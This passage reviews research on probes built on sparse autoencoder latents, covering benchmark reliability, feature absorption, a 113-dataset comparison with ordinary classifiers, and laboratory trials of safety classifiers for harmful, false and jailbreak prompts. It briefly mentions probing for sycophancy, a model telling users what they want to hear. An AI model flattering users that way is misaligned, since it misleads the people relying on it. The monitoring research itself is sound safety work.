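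The frozen encoder is the fairest random baseline for probing, and the trained SAE beats it by 8 points with one latent and 12 with five. But the frozen encoder still scores 0.73, which is high for random weights. Much of that score probably comes from selection, because the probing test picks out latents that happen to lie close to the concept. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest one to a given concept will typically have a similarity of about 0.09, more than four times the usual value.

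A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found real concepts. The SAE's lead over a random baseline is more informative. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

### How far to trust the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench by damaging a real SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents. The other was a random projection, with random weights and one threshold for all latents, set so that about as many latents were active as in the original. The probing scores below are from probes that use five latents.

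| SAE | Probing | Automated interpretation | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random projection | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the dictionary, but neither probing nor automated interpretation detected the damage, because both depend only on the encoder. The random projection scored 0.744, close to the frozen encoder's 0.73 in the other study, although the two SAEs differ in design and width. With five latents, a score in the low 0.70s on this test may not require learned features.

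The probing test is also noisy. Chanin ran it five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. Based on the spread of the scores, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five, for the difference to be meaningful. A gap like 0.69 against 0.72 is hard to interpret without repeated runs. In a newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 is enough. That version was the most reliable measure in the audit.

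Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known, to test whether probing scores reflect SAE quality. The scores mostly rose with the match between learned and true directions. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features it had room to learn, even though the match varied from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a bad SAE but is poor at distinguishing a fair one from a good one.

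Two other SAEBench measures did much worse. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained only on male doctors and female nurses, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the latents for gender. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the latents for one profession harms only that profession's classifier. With 50 or more latents deleted, TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

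### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Probes can classify digits from an untrained network, and SAEs can also extract features that can be described from one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

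A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were close to chance for a control network that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that this is because an ordinary random network still treats the same word consistently and most words are rare, so an SAE can find latents that respond to single words. Such latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, the activity was more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there stood for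 more abstract concepts.

So the SAEs did learn different things from trained networks than from random ones, but the interpretation score did not detect the difference. The score separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. An easily described latent may therefore reflect only the text, not anything the network learned from it.

### Why a latent for mammals can miss pigs

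Some SAE faults follow from the training objective. One is feature absorption, which can happen when one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "mammal" with a direction m and "pig" with a direction p at right angles to m. The activation is m for most mammals and m + p for pigs, because a pig is a mammal.

An SAE could have one latent for the mammal direction m and one for the pig direction p, with both active on pigs. It could also give the pig latent the combined direction (m + p)/√2 and switch the mammal latent off whenever there is a pig. The mammal latent can do this with encoder weights of m − p, whose dot product is 1 with m and 0 with m + p. Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but for a pig the second uses one active latent instead of two and lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves for a general version of this case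 that the sparsity penalty falls as the specific latent absorbs more, with no loss of reconstruction.

The resulting latent looks like a mammal detector but has unexplained gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern for spelling, where a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them but not to an arbitrary 5%.

An ordinary probe trained on the label "mammal" can use w = m, which gives pigs the same score as other mammals. An SAE probe can compensate by adding the pig latent, but every other absorbed animal requires another of its k latents. Absorption is therefore one reason a classifier built on a few latents may miss cases that a probe on the raw activation catches.

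### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a partial remedy. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), several SAEs of increasing size share one list of latents, and each must reconstruct the activation by itself. In the SynthSAEBench experiments, for instance, the sizes were 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The training loss adds up the errors at every size:

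loss = ‖h − ĥ₁₂₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₅₁₂‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₄₀₉₆‖²

Suppose the mammal latent is among the first 128 and the pig latent comes later. The smallest SAE must then reconstruct a pig without the pig latent. The squared error is 2 if the mammal latent is off and 1 if it is on, so training now favors keeping the mammal latent active on pigs.

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and probing, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs but worsened more in the other designs. Two of the five best scores were on SCR and TPP, which are weak evidence after Chanin's audit. The gains on absorption are better supported because the design directly targets the cause of absorption.

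Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of any SAE on SynthSAEBench, at 0.88, but this was still well below the probes' score. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

### One direction that hides the errors

Explained variance has another weakness on real models. Many transformers produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score whatever it does with the rest. If the direction holds a share s of the variance and the SAE gets it almost exactly right, then

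unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − s)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for three of the models also used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct this direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it from many different sets of partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out, and the training objective does not favour any one set. Deleting one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important.

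To correct for this, Delisle and Tan subtract the direction before training and add it back exactly after reconstruction. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% for the other models. In the affected models, the latents that mattered most to predictions also became much more consistent between training runs. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in another run, with or without the correction.

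Classification hardly benefited. Delisle and Tan trained SAE probes with 20 latents on four text datasets, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model. Massive activations also can't explain the weak results on Gemma-2-2B, the model used in most of the tests above. In Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that Chanin's audit drew on, the error outside the dominant direction was typically no more than 5% higher than the reported error.

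## A comparison on 113 labelled datasets

Most of the tests above compare SAEs with other SAEs or with random baselines. Someone who needs a classifier has to choose instead between an SAE probe and an ordinary classifier on the same activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared these options on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the open model Gemma-2-9B. With plenty of good training data, SAE probes did slightly worse than ordinary classifiers. They also gave no overall advantage when the training data was scarce, unbalanced, partly mislabelled or different in kind from the test data.

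The researchers had expected the first result, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They added the harder conditions because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have the advantage there.

### The tasks and the classifiers

Some of the tasks are easy, such as detecting the phrase "living room" or recognising Python code. Others are hard even for people, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Each test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

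In the main experiments, every classifier reads only the last token's activation. The SAE probes had five competitors, all trained on the raw activation:

- logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activation to the directions along which it varies most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by looking at the most similar training examples
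- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron with one to three hidden layers.

The researchers tried ten settings for each method, such as different penalties on large weights. They kept the setting with the best AUROC on validation data, which is labelled data held back from training. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five methods. The main results come from layer 20, where these baselines did best.

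The team first tried SAE probes with every Gemma Scope SAE at that layer. The number of latents hardly mattered, but probes worked better with a higher L0 and a larger k. The team therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and trained probes on each with k = 16 and k = 128, for a total of six SAE probes per task.

These preliminary results weaken the case for sparse codes. The probes did better when L0 was higher, meaning the code was less sparse, although SAEs are designed to be sparse. On most datasets, a probe's AUROC also rose fairly smoothly as k went from 1 to 512. If each concept had its own latent, AUROC should level off after the first few, so this suggests that the signal is spread over many latents.

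### Choosing a method before seeing the test scores

The main measure imitates a practitioner who has to choose a classifier without access to the test set. For each dataset, the researchers did the following:

1. Train the five baselines and pick the one with the highest validation AUROC.
2. Record the AUROC of that method on the test set.
3. Add the six SAE probes to the list and pick again by validation AUROC.
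4. Record the test AUROC of the new choice and subtract the first figure from it.

They call this the "quiver of arrows", where the SAE probes are the new arrows. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.92 on validation data and 0.91 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. The practitioner would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.01 on the test set. If the SAE probe had instead scored 0.90 on validation data and 0.93 on the test set, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression, and the test score would not have changed.

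This guards against a common error, which is to overestimate the best of several probes because chance helped it score highest. On a test set of 100 examples, an AUROC near 0.9 has a sampling error of about 0.03. If six probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.04 too high. With 1,945 examples the overestimate falls to about 0.01, which is still large compared with the differences in this study. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong baseline.

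The measure puts SAEs at a disadvantage. With 1,024 training examples, the validation set has only about 205, so some SAE probes will score best on it by luck and then do worse on the test set. Having six extra candidates makes this more likely. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, without this selection step, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

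### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Same | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Same | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
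| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Lower on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often lower |

The table shows how large the gap is on each of 46 of the tasks when data is ample. It compares logistic regression on the raw activation with an SAE probe that uses 128 latents from the SAE with an L0 of 408.

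| Task | Logistic regression | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Headline is about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 |
| Common-sense claim is true | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Medical text is about digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.563 |

The common-sense task is the only one of the 46 on which this SAE probe scored higher than logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.015 lower on average. On the 21 tasks where logistic regression scored at least 0.99, leaving little room for improvement, the average gap was only 0.004. On the other 25 it was 0.025.

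With very few examples, most methods separate the validation data perfectly, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which is why the procedure picked them so often when data was scarce. Those picks aren't evidence that SAE probes are better, but they make this part of the experiment closer to a direct comparison, and the average still didn't improve.

With imbalanced data, the procedure chose SAE probes more often when the imbalance was extreme, again without an overall gain. In the test with wrong labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so the team could not use them to pick the best method. Instead, the team compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE. The SAE probe won on some datasets at most of the noise levels but lost on average.

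The team repeated all but the distribution-shift test on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same overall result. On a few datasets, SAE probes had a clearer advantage than they had on any dataset with Gemma. The Llama SAE had an L0 of only 55, which may have worsened its probes' performance, given how much a higher L0 helped on Gemma.

### The "living room" latent in French

Meaningful latents should help most under distribution shift, because a latent for the right concept should still work when the surrounding text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on the usual data and tested on 300 altered examples from each of eight tasks. They changed the language in three tasks. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, a grammar task and a reasoning task, they used existing versions that were deliberately extreme.

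Logistic regression generalised better overall. The comparison was a little unfair to the SAE probes, because the team used an SAE with an L0 of 114, whose latents have public descriptions, rather than one of the high-L0 SAEs that had made the best probes. Eight datasets are also too few to estimate the average gap precisely.

The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent, described as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors", separated the English texts with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored 0.64 on the French translations. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any translation, and did not respond to the French one at all.

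A latent that is zero on every text has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair of texts is a tie. A latent that is active on 28% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones would score 0.64. So this latent detects an English phrase, and its description is too broad. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wanted. The training labels fit "contains the English phrase" just as well as "mentions a living room", and the SAE happened to have a latent for the first.

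The probe's other latents didn't make up for this. Here are four of the eight that differed most between positive and negative training texts:

| Description of the latent | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

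The latent for computing terms looks like an accident of the training data, since it does very well in English and slightly worse than guessing in French. If such latents were the main problem, removing them should fix the probe. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight latents for three tasks. They then had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance, and told it to mark down latents that the shift would make misleading. Finally, they trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

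Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the preprint's main text reports an "increase" of 0.077 after pruning. This is almost certainly a drop, because the same text concludes that the task needs all eight latents and, according to the caption of the matching figure, one dataset did not improve.

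Even where pruning helped, the gain was small. The "living room" latent's score fell by 0.35 from English to French, more than ten times the gain from pruning. The ranking was also unreliable, since o1 put the laboratory latent last although it scored highest in French. Accidental latents do some harm, but the bigger problem is that the relevant latents don't generalise.

### Newer SAE designs and later reruns

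Between 2023 and 2025, SAE designs got considerably better at reconstructing activations with few latents. To see whether this helped probes, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 12 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They averaged each SAE's test AUROC over the datasets and compared the designs using the best L0 for each. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

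In *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026), Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow reran the benchmark with a new SAE design. Their SAE applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then uses the same direction to detect each latent and to rebuild the activation from it. On Gemma-2-2B, this design beat the available SAEs in SAEBench's probing test, but the gain on the 113 datasets was marginal. A Matryoshka SAE matched the new design at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20 in the one configuration where a comparison was possible.

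The experiments by Noroozi and colleagues don't establish their claim that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections of the 2025 study. They limited the raw-activation baseline to the same small number of entries as the SAE probes, whereas an ordinary probe uses all 2,304. They also ran only the ample-data condition. However, they found that among SAEs with 40, 80, 160 or 320 active latents, the least sparse always did best on the 113 datasets, which supports the earlier study.

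The comparison on Gemma-2-2B by Barin Pacela and colleagues was stricter because the ordinary probe had the whole activation. A TopK SAE did slightly worse than that probe. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports a similar result from a search for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma-2 models. The SAE probe was less accurate but easier to interpret. It had large weights on a handful of latents and near-zero weights on the rest, while the ordinary probe spread small weights across the whole activation.

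In real monitoring problems, positives can be far rarer than the 5% minimum in the 2025 study. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on Gemma-2-9B with 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. The five best probes had an average AUROC 0.045 higher with this training data than with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. Their SAE probes used the same selection method as the 2025 study, but with 1,024 latents. A wider SAE with an L0 of 259 also did worse here than a narrower one with an L0 of 408.

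Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam emails to enlarge the training set. SAE probes kept improving even at 10 or 20 times the original size, while ordinary linear probes levelled off. This is a single, fairly easy task, but few other results point to a kind of training data that suits SAE probes better. The researchers also probed newer Qwen3 models and found that larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. They had no public SAEs for those models, so they used transcoders, which are related sparse networks that predict a block's output from its input.

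### A positive result with different inputs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested SAE probes on three Gemma 2 models, with tasks such as detecting toxic comments and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The SAE probes had an F1, averaged over the classes, above 0.8, and often beat both a probe on the raw activations and a classifier based on word counts.

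Their method differs from the 2025 benchmark's in three ways. First, they add up each latent's values over all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token. Second, they convert the sum to 1 if it is above 1 and to 0 otherwise. For example, a latent with the values 0, 0.7 and 0.6 over three tokens has a sum of 1.3, which becomes 1. Third, they give the classifier all the latents, up to 131,000 of them, rather than a chosen few.

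Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE probe information from every token, but gave the raw-activation probe only the last token. A fair test would also need a raw-activation probe that combines information from all tokens, which they did not include. Their result shows that SAE latents summed over a text make good inputs for a classifier, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the SAE and how much from using the whole text.

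Kantamneni and colleagues tested the yes-or-no step and found that it made their own pooled SAE probes worse. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens instead of the sum, and used 128 latents instead of all of them, so the test was not an exact replication. Using all the latents could change the result, because their probes kept improving as they used more.

Gallifant and colleagues' results across languages also qualify the "living room" example. They trained toxicity classifiers in one language and tested them in another, using data in five languages. Classifiers trained in the test language did best, but those trained on English did only moderately worse. A single latent may be specific to English while a classifier that uses thousands of latents still has enough that work in other languages.

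### Video and protein models

SAE probes have also done better in a few tests outside language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a clip. The task was to decide whether an object changes state, for example in shape or texture, during an eight-second clip filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

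Tjitrahardja trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32, then compared linear classifiers on its latents with ones on the raw activations. The training set had 3,000 clips from 90 videos, and the validation set had 2,000 clips from 60 other videos. Both classifiers kept each clip's 32 time steps separate, so both could use the timing of events. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.702 for the raw activations, even though the SAE explained only 71% of the activations' variance.

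The study gives no error bars and uses a single split of the data. If the 2,000 clips were independent, each AUROC would have a sampling error of about 0.01, and a gap of 0.049 would be unlikely to be due to chance. But clips from the same video resemble one another, so the true error is larger. A more serious concern is that Tjitrahardja trained the two classifiers differently, fitting the raw-activation probe with a standard logistic regression routine and the SAE probe with a different optimiser for a fixed 50 passes over the data. With 32,768 inputs to one classifier, 524,288 to the other and only 3,000 training clips, differences in how the classifiers avoid overfitting could easily account for a gap of this size. Training both in the same way, with a tuned penalty on large weights, would show whether they do.

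A two-day hackathon project from 2026 did the same kind of comparison on two protein models, RFDiffusion3 and RoseTTAFold3. The probes had to tell proteins linked to virulence from harmless ones, with 220 proteins for training and 55 for testing. The team kept similar proteins on the same side of the split so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a protein's relatives. With this split, the best SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.817 ± 0.10, compared with 0.763 for the raw activations at the same point in the network.

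The uncertainty is about twice the difference, so this is very weak evidence for SAEs. The team also tested five places in the two models and reported the comparison from the one where the SAE probe did best. In most of the other places, the SAE probe did worse than the raw activations. The quiver of arrows rules out this kind of after-the-fact selection.

### What a classification test can show

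In the 113-dataset study, both kinds of probe start from the same activations and labels, so the comparison tests whether an SAE's latents make a known label easier to learn. The latents generally did not help for the SAEs and models tested. This result matters to anyone who wants a classifier, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the latents correspond to concepts the model uses.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as a proxy for how useful SAEs are, though a better one than reconstruction error. They point out that even a perfect dictionary of the model's true concepts might help a probe only slightly, so a good SAE could fail the test. They suggested checking this where the true concepts are known. Simulations by Barin Pacela and colleagues suggest that a perfect dictionary can help a lot, at least on new combinations of artificial concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso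 found that trained SAEs also lagged behind ordinary probes on artificial data. They attribute the gap to a real limitation of current SAEs rather than to noisy language-model tests.

AUROC can also hide differences between probes. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, ordinary probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999 but still made some wrong yes-or-no decisions. On the many tasks where both kinds of probe score above 0.99, AUROC would not reveal differences in such errors. Good scores can also come from shortcuts. On three datasets of news topics, a single latent scored about 0.99 because it tracked the length of the text. An ordinary test set contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a probe that relies on the shortcut still scores well.

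The study is also limited by reading only the last token. The researchers accept that SAE probes might eventually come out ahead with more work, but they ask that baselines get the same effort. They present the study as one careful data point rather than a verdict on SAEs as a whole. They think the best remaining case for SAEs is in tasks that require interpretation, such as finding out what a classifier has picked up from its training data. A benchmark that supplies every label in advance cannot measure whether an SAE would suggest a concept nobody had thought to label.

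## Trials on harmful, false and deceptive text

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested whether safety classifiers work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. Anthropic found that latents worked slightly better on some data. Google DeepMind found that they worked worse, which contributed to its decision to put less work into SAEs. OpenAI found that they worked better on most tasks but sometimes transferred worse to new kinds of text.

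Pooling explains much of the disagreement. An SAE probe that reads a whole text often outperforms an ordinary probe that reads only one token, but most of that advantage disappears when the ordinary probe also reads the whole text.

### What each laboratory tested

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes classifiers built to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The team trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and on one set written by people. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents, and gave the SAEs extra biology text during training. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might show at a lab meeting.

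*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports on detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. The data consisted of 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples from other sources. Both the training and shifted sets included harmful requests that looked innocent and innocent ones that looked harmful.

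Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI worked with GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token. Their four tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. They sampled five answers to each factual question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. The SAE probes used the 1,000 latents that differed most between the two classes.

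| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes on familiar text | Equal or slightly better | Nearly perfect with about 20 latents, like the ordinary probe | Better on most tasks |
| SAE probes on shifted text | Better on translated and encoded prompts, slightly worse on human-written ones | Worse | Worse transfer in two of four cases |
| Main input to the ordinary probe | Last token, or the maximum of each entry | One fixed token, or a maximum over tokens | Last token |

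DeepMind's ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. An SAE probe could at best have tied with it, so this trial could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. The result is still informative because the team had expected sparse probes to hold up better than ordinary ones when the text changed. Instead, the best single latent could not fit the training set, and probes with more latents fitted it well but lost accuracy on the shifted examples.

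### Why maxima suit latents

Tillman and Mossing found that their SAE probes needed max pooling to do well, but that max pooling the raw activations made the ordinary probe worse.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries, and a concept is present at a token when the first entry is larger than the second. One text has the token activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the concept is present at its first token. Another has (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the concept never appears. The maximum of each entry is (1, 1) for both texts, so a classifier that sees only these maxima can't tell the texts apart. But a latent that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) has a maximum of 1 on the first text and 0 on the second.

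Taking the maximum across tokens works for the latent because a high value means something is present. A single entry of the residual stream usually has no such meaning, and its large negative values may matter as much as its large positive ones. Taking the maximum of these entries discards the negative values and mixes entries from different tokens.

An ordinary probe can avoid this problem by scoring each token before pooling. This matters when pooling takes the maximum, because a higher probe score means more of the concept, but a higher value in one coordinate of the activation need not. Averaging gives the same result either way, because the average of w·h over the tokens equals w times the average activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token before averaging, which also shows where in the text the signal came from.

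Pooling can make a large difference without any SAE. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes on models' written reasoning to predict whether the models would then produce something harmful. The average AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone. The last token did worst in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

Sparsity may not be why pooled SAE probes work. Tillman and Mossing also took the maxima of the encoder's weighted sums, before the step that sets most latents to zero, and the classifiers did about equally well. The benefit seems to come from taking a maximum along each of many useful directions.

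### An ordinary probe that learns where to look

Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger competitor for pooled SAE probes, which learns how much weight to give each token. For a text with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, its score is

score = Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ)

The sums run over all the tokens. Training sets two lists of weights, v and q, each as long as an activation. The list v measures the concept at a token, as an ordinary probe does, and q determines how much that token counts. The token weights aₜ always add up to 1. This is called an attention-pooled probe because attention inside a transformer combines tokens in a similar way.

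Suppose a text has three tokens, and v·h is 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1. If q·h is 0, 3 and 0, the middle token gets a weight of 0.91 and the other two get 0.045 each, so the score, which is the weighted average of v·h, is 1.83. Reading only the last token would give 0.1, and a plain average would give 0.73. If q is zero, the probe computes the plain average. The weights depend on the text, so the probe isn't strictly linear, but it has only about twice as many parameters as an ordinary probe.

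Kantamneni and colleagues counted how often an SAE probe beat the competition under three conditions:

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probes read | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum of each latent | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maxima, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

Pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, and a better baseline then lowered it to 8.7%. The preprint describes the pooling test as covering 60 datasets, but these percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop to 8.7% therefore depends on only five datasets. SAE probes still lost most of the time in both pooled comparisons.

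None of the three laboratories reported an attention-pooled baseline. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both of their classifiers, and Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on their task. In OpenAI's main comparison, as in Gallifant and colleagues', the SAE probes read every token but the ordinary probes read only one, which weakens both comparisons.

### Where in the text the signal is

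The value of pooling also depends on the task. DeepMind's team found that taking the maximum over all tokens was only slightly better than reading the token that marks the end of the user's turn. They think the model had already gathered the evidence about harmful intent at that token, which would explain why pooling added little.

OpenAI's moderation passages were often hundreds of tokens long, and a violent sentence could appear anywhere. On film reviews, by contrast, pooled SAE probes trained on few examples did worse at classifying sentiment than probes on the last token. The SAE probe improved when Tillman and Mossing gave it the last token instead, and a version that used the encoder's sums before sparsification was competitive with the ordinary probe. Their explanation is that the last token already summarises the sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise.

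Anthropic's results varied in a similar way. Max pooling helped on the synthetic prompts, while reading the last token worked better on the human-written ones. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested that the classifier may learn more peculiarities of the synthetic training data because pooling gives it about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

Bricken and colleagues report that max pooling helped raw activations as well as latents on the synthetic sets, which doesn't fit the account above. OpenAI and the 113-dataset study both found that max pooling hurt raw activations. The synthetic prompts may have contained unusually strong clues that survived the pooling, but nobody has tested this.

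### Translated prompts and unfamiliar datasets

The strongest result for SAEs in Anthropic's trial came from a test set that the team translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into other text encodings. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts.

This is compatible with the "living room" latent missing the French phrase, because Anthropic's classifier could draw on many latents. The SAE was also trained on an unusual mix, 90% of it biology data, so it may have learned biological concepts in more detail than a general-purpose SAE of the same size would. The result shows that SAE probes can transfer well across languages, but one topic in a preliminary study can't establish that they usually do.

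By contrast, SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages in OpenAI's trial. Tillman and Mossing trained harassment and violence classifiers on English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations, where the methods performed more similarly.

Tillman and Mossing compared methods at the same level of performance on familiar text. For example, if two probes both scored 0.90 in English, the SAE probe tended to score lower in other languages. With the same number of training examples, though, the SAE probe often scored higher in English, so its score in other languages was not necessarily lower. The comparison does show that part of its lead in English did not carry over.

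In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, tested transfer more broadly, using 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then tested the probes on each dataset after training them on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On datasets left out of training, it was 0.912, compared with 0.838 for the SAE probe.

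Although the SAE probe was less accurate overall, it was more accurate than the ordinary probe on 9 of the 17 datasets. About 70% of the overall difference comes from a single large dataset, on which the SAE probe was 26% accurate and the ordinary probe 63%.

On Gemma-3-27B, though, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3% for the ordinary probe. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 may explain part of that gap. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.920 on Gemma, slightly higher than on Llama, where its accuracy was 81.8%. So it ranked Gemma's prompts well but put many of them on the wrong side of the cut-off. Fomin gives no AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma, so it isn't clear which probe ranked the prompts better.

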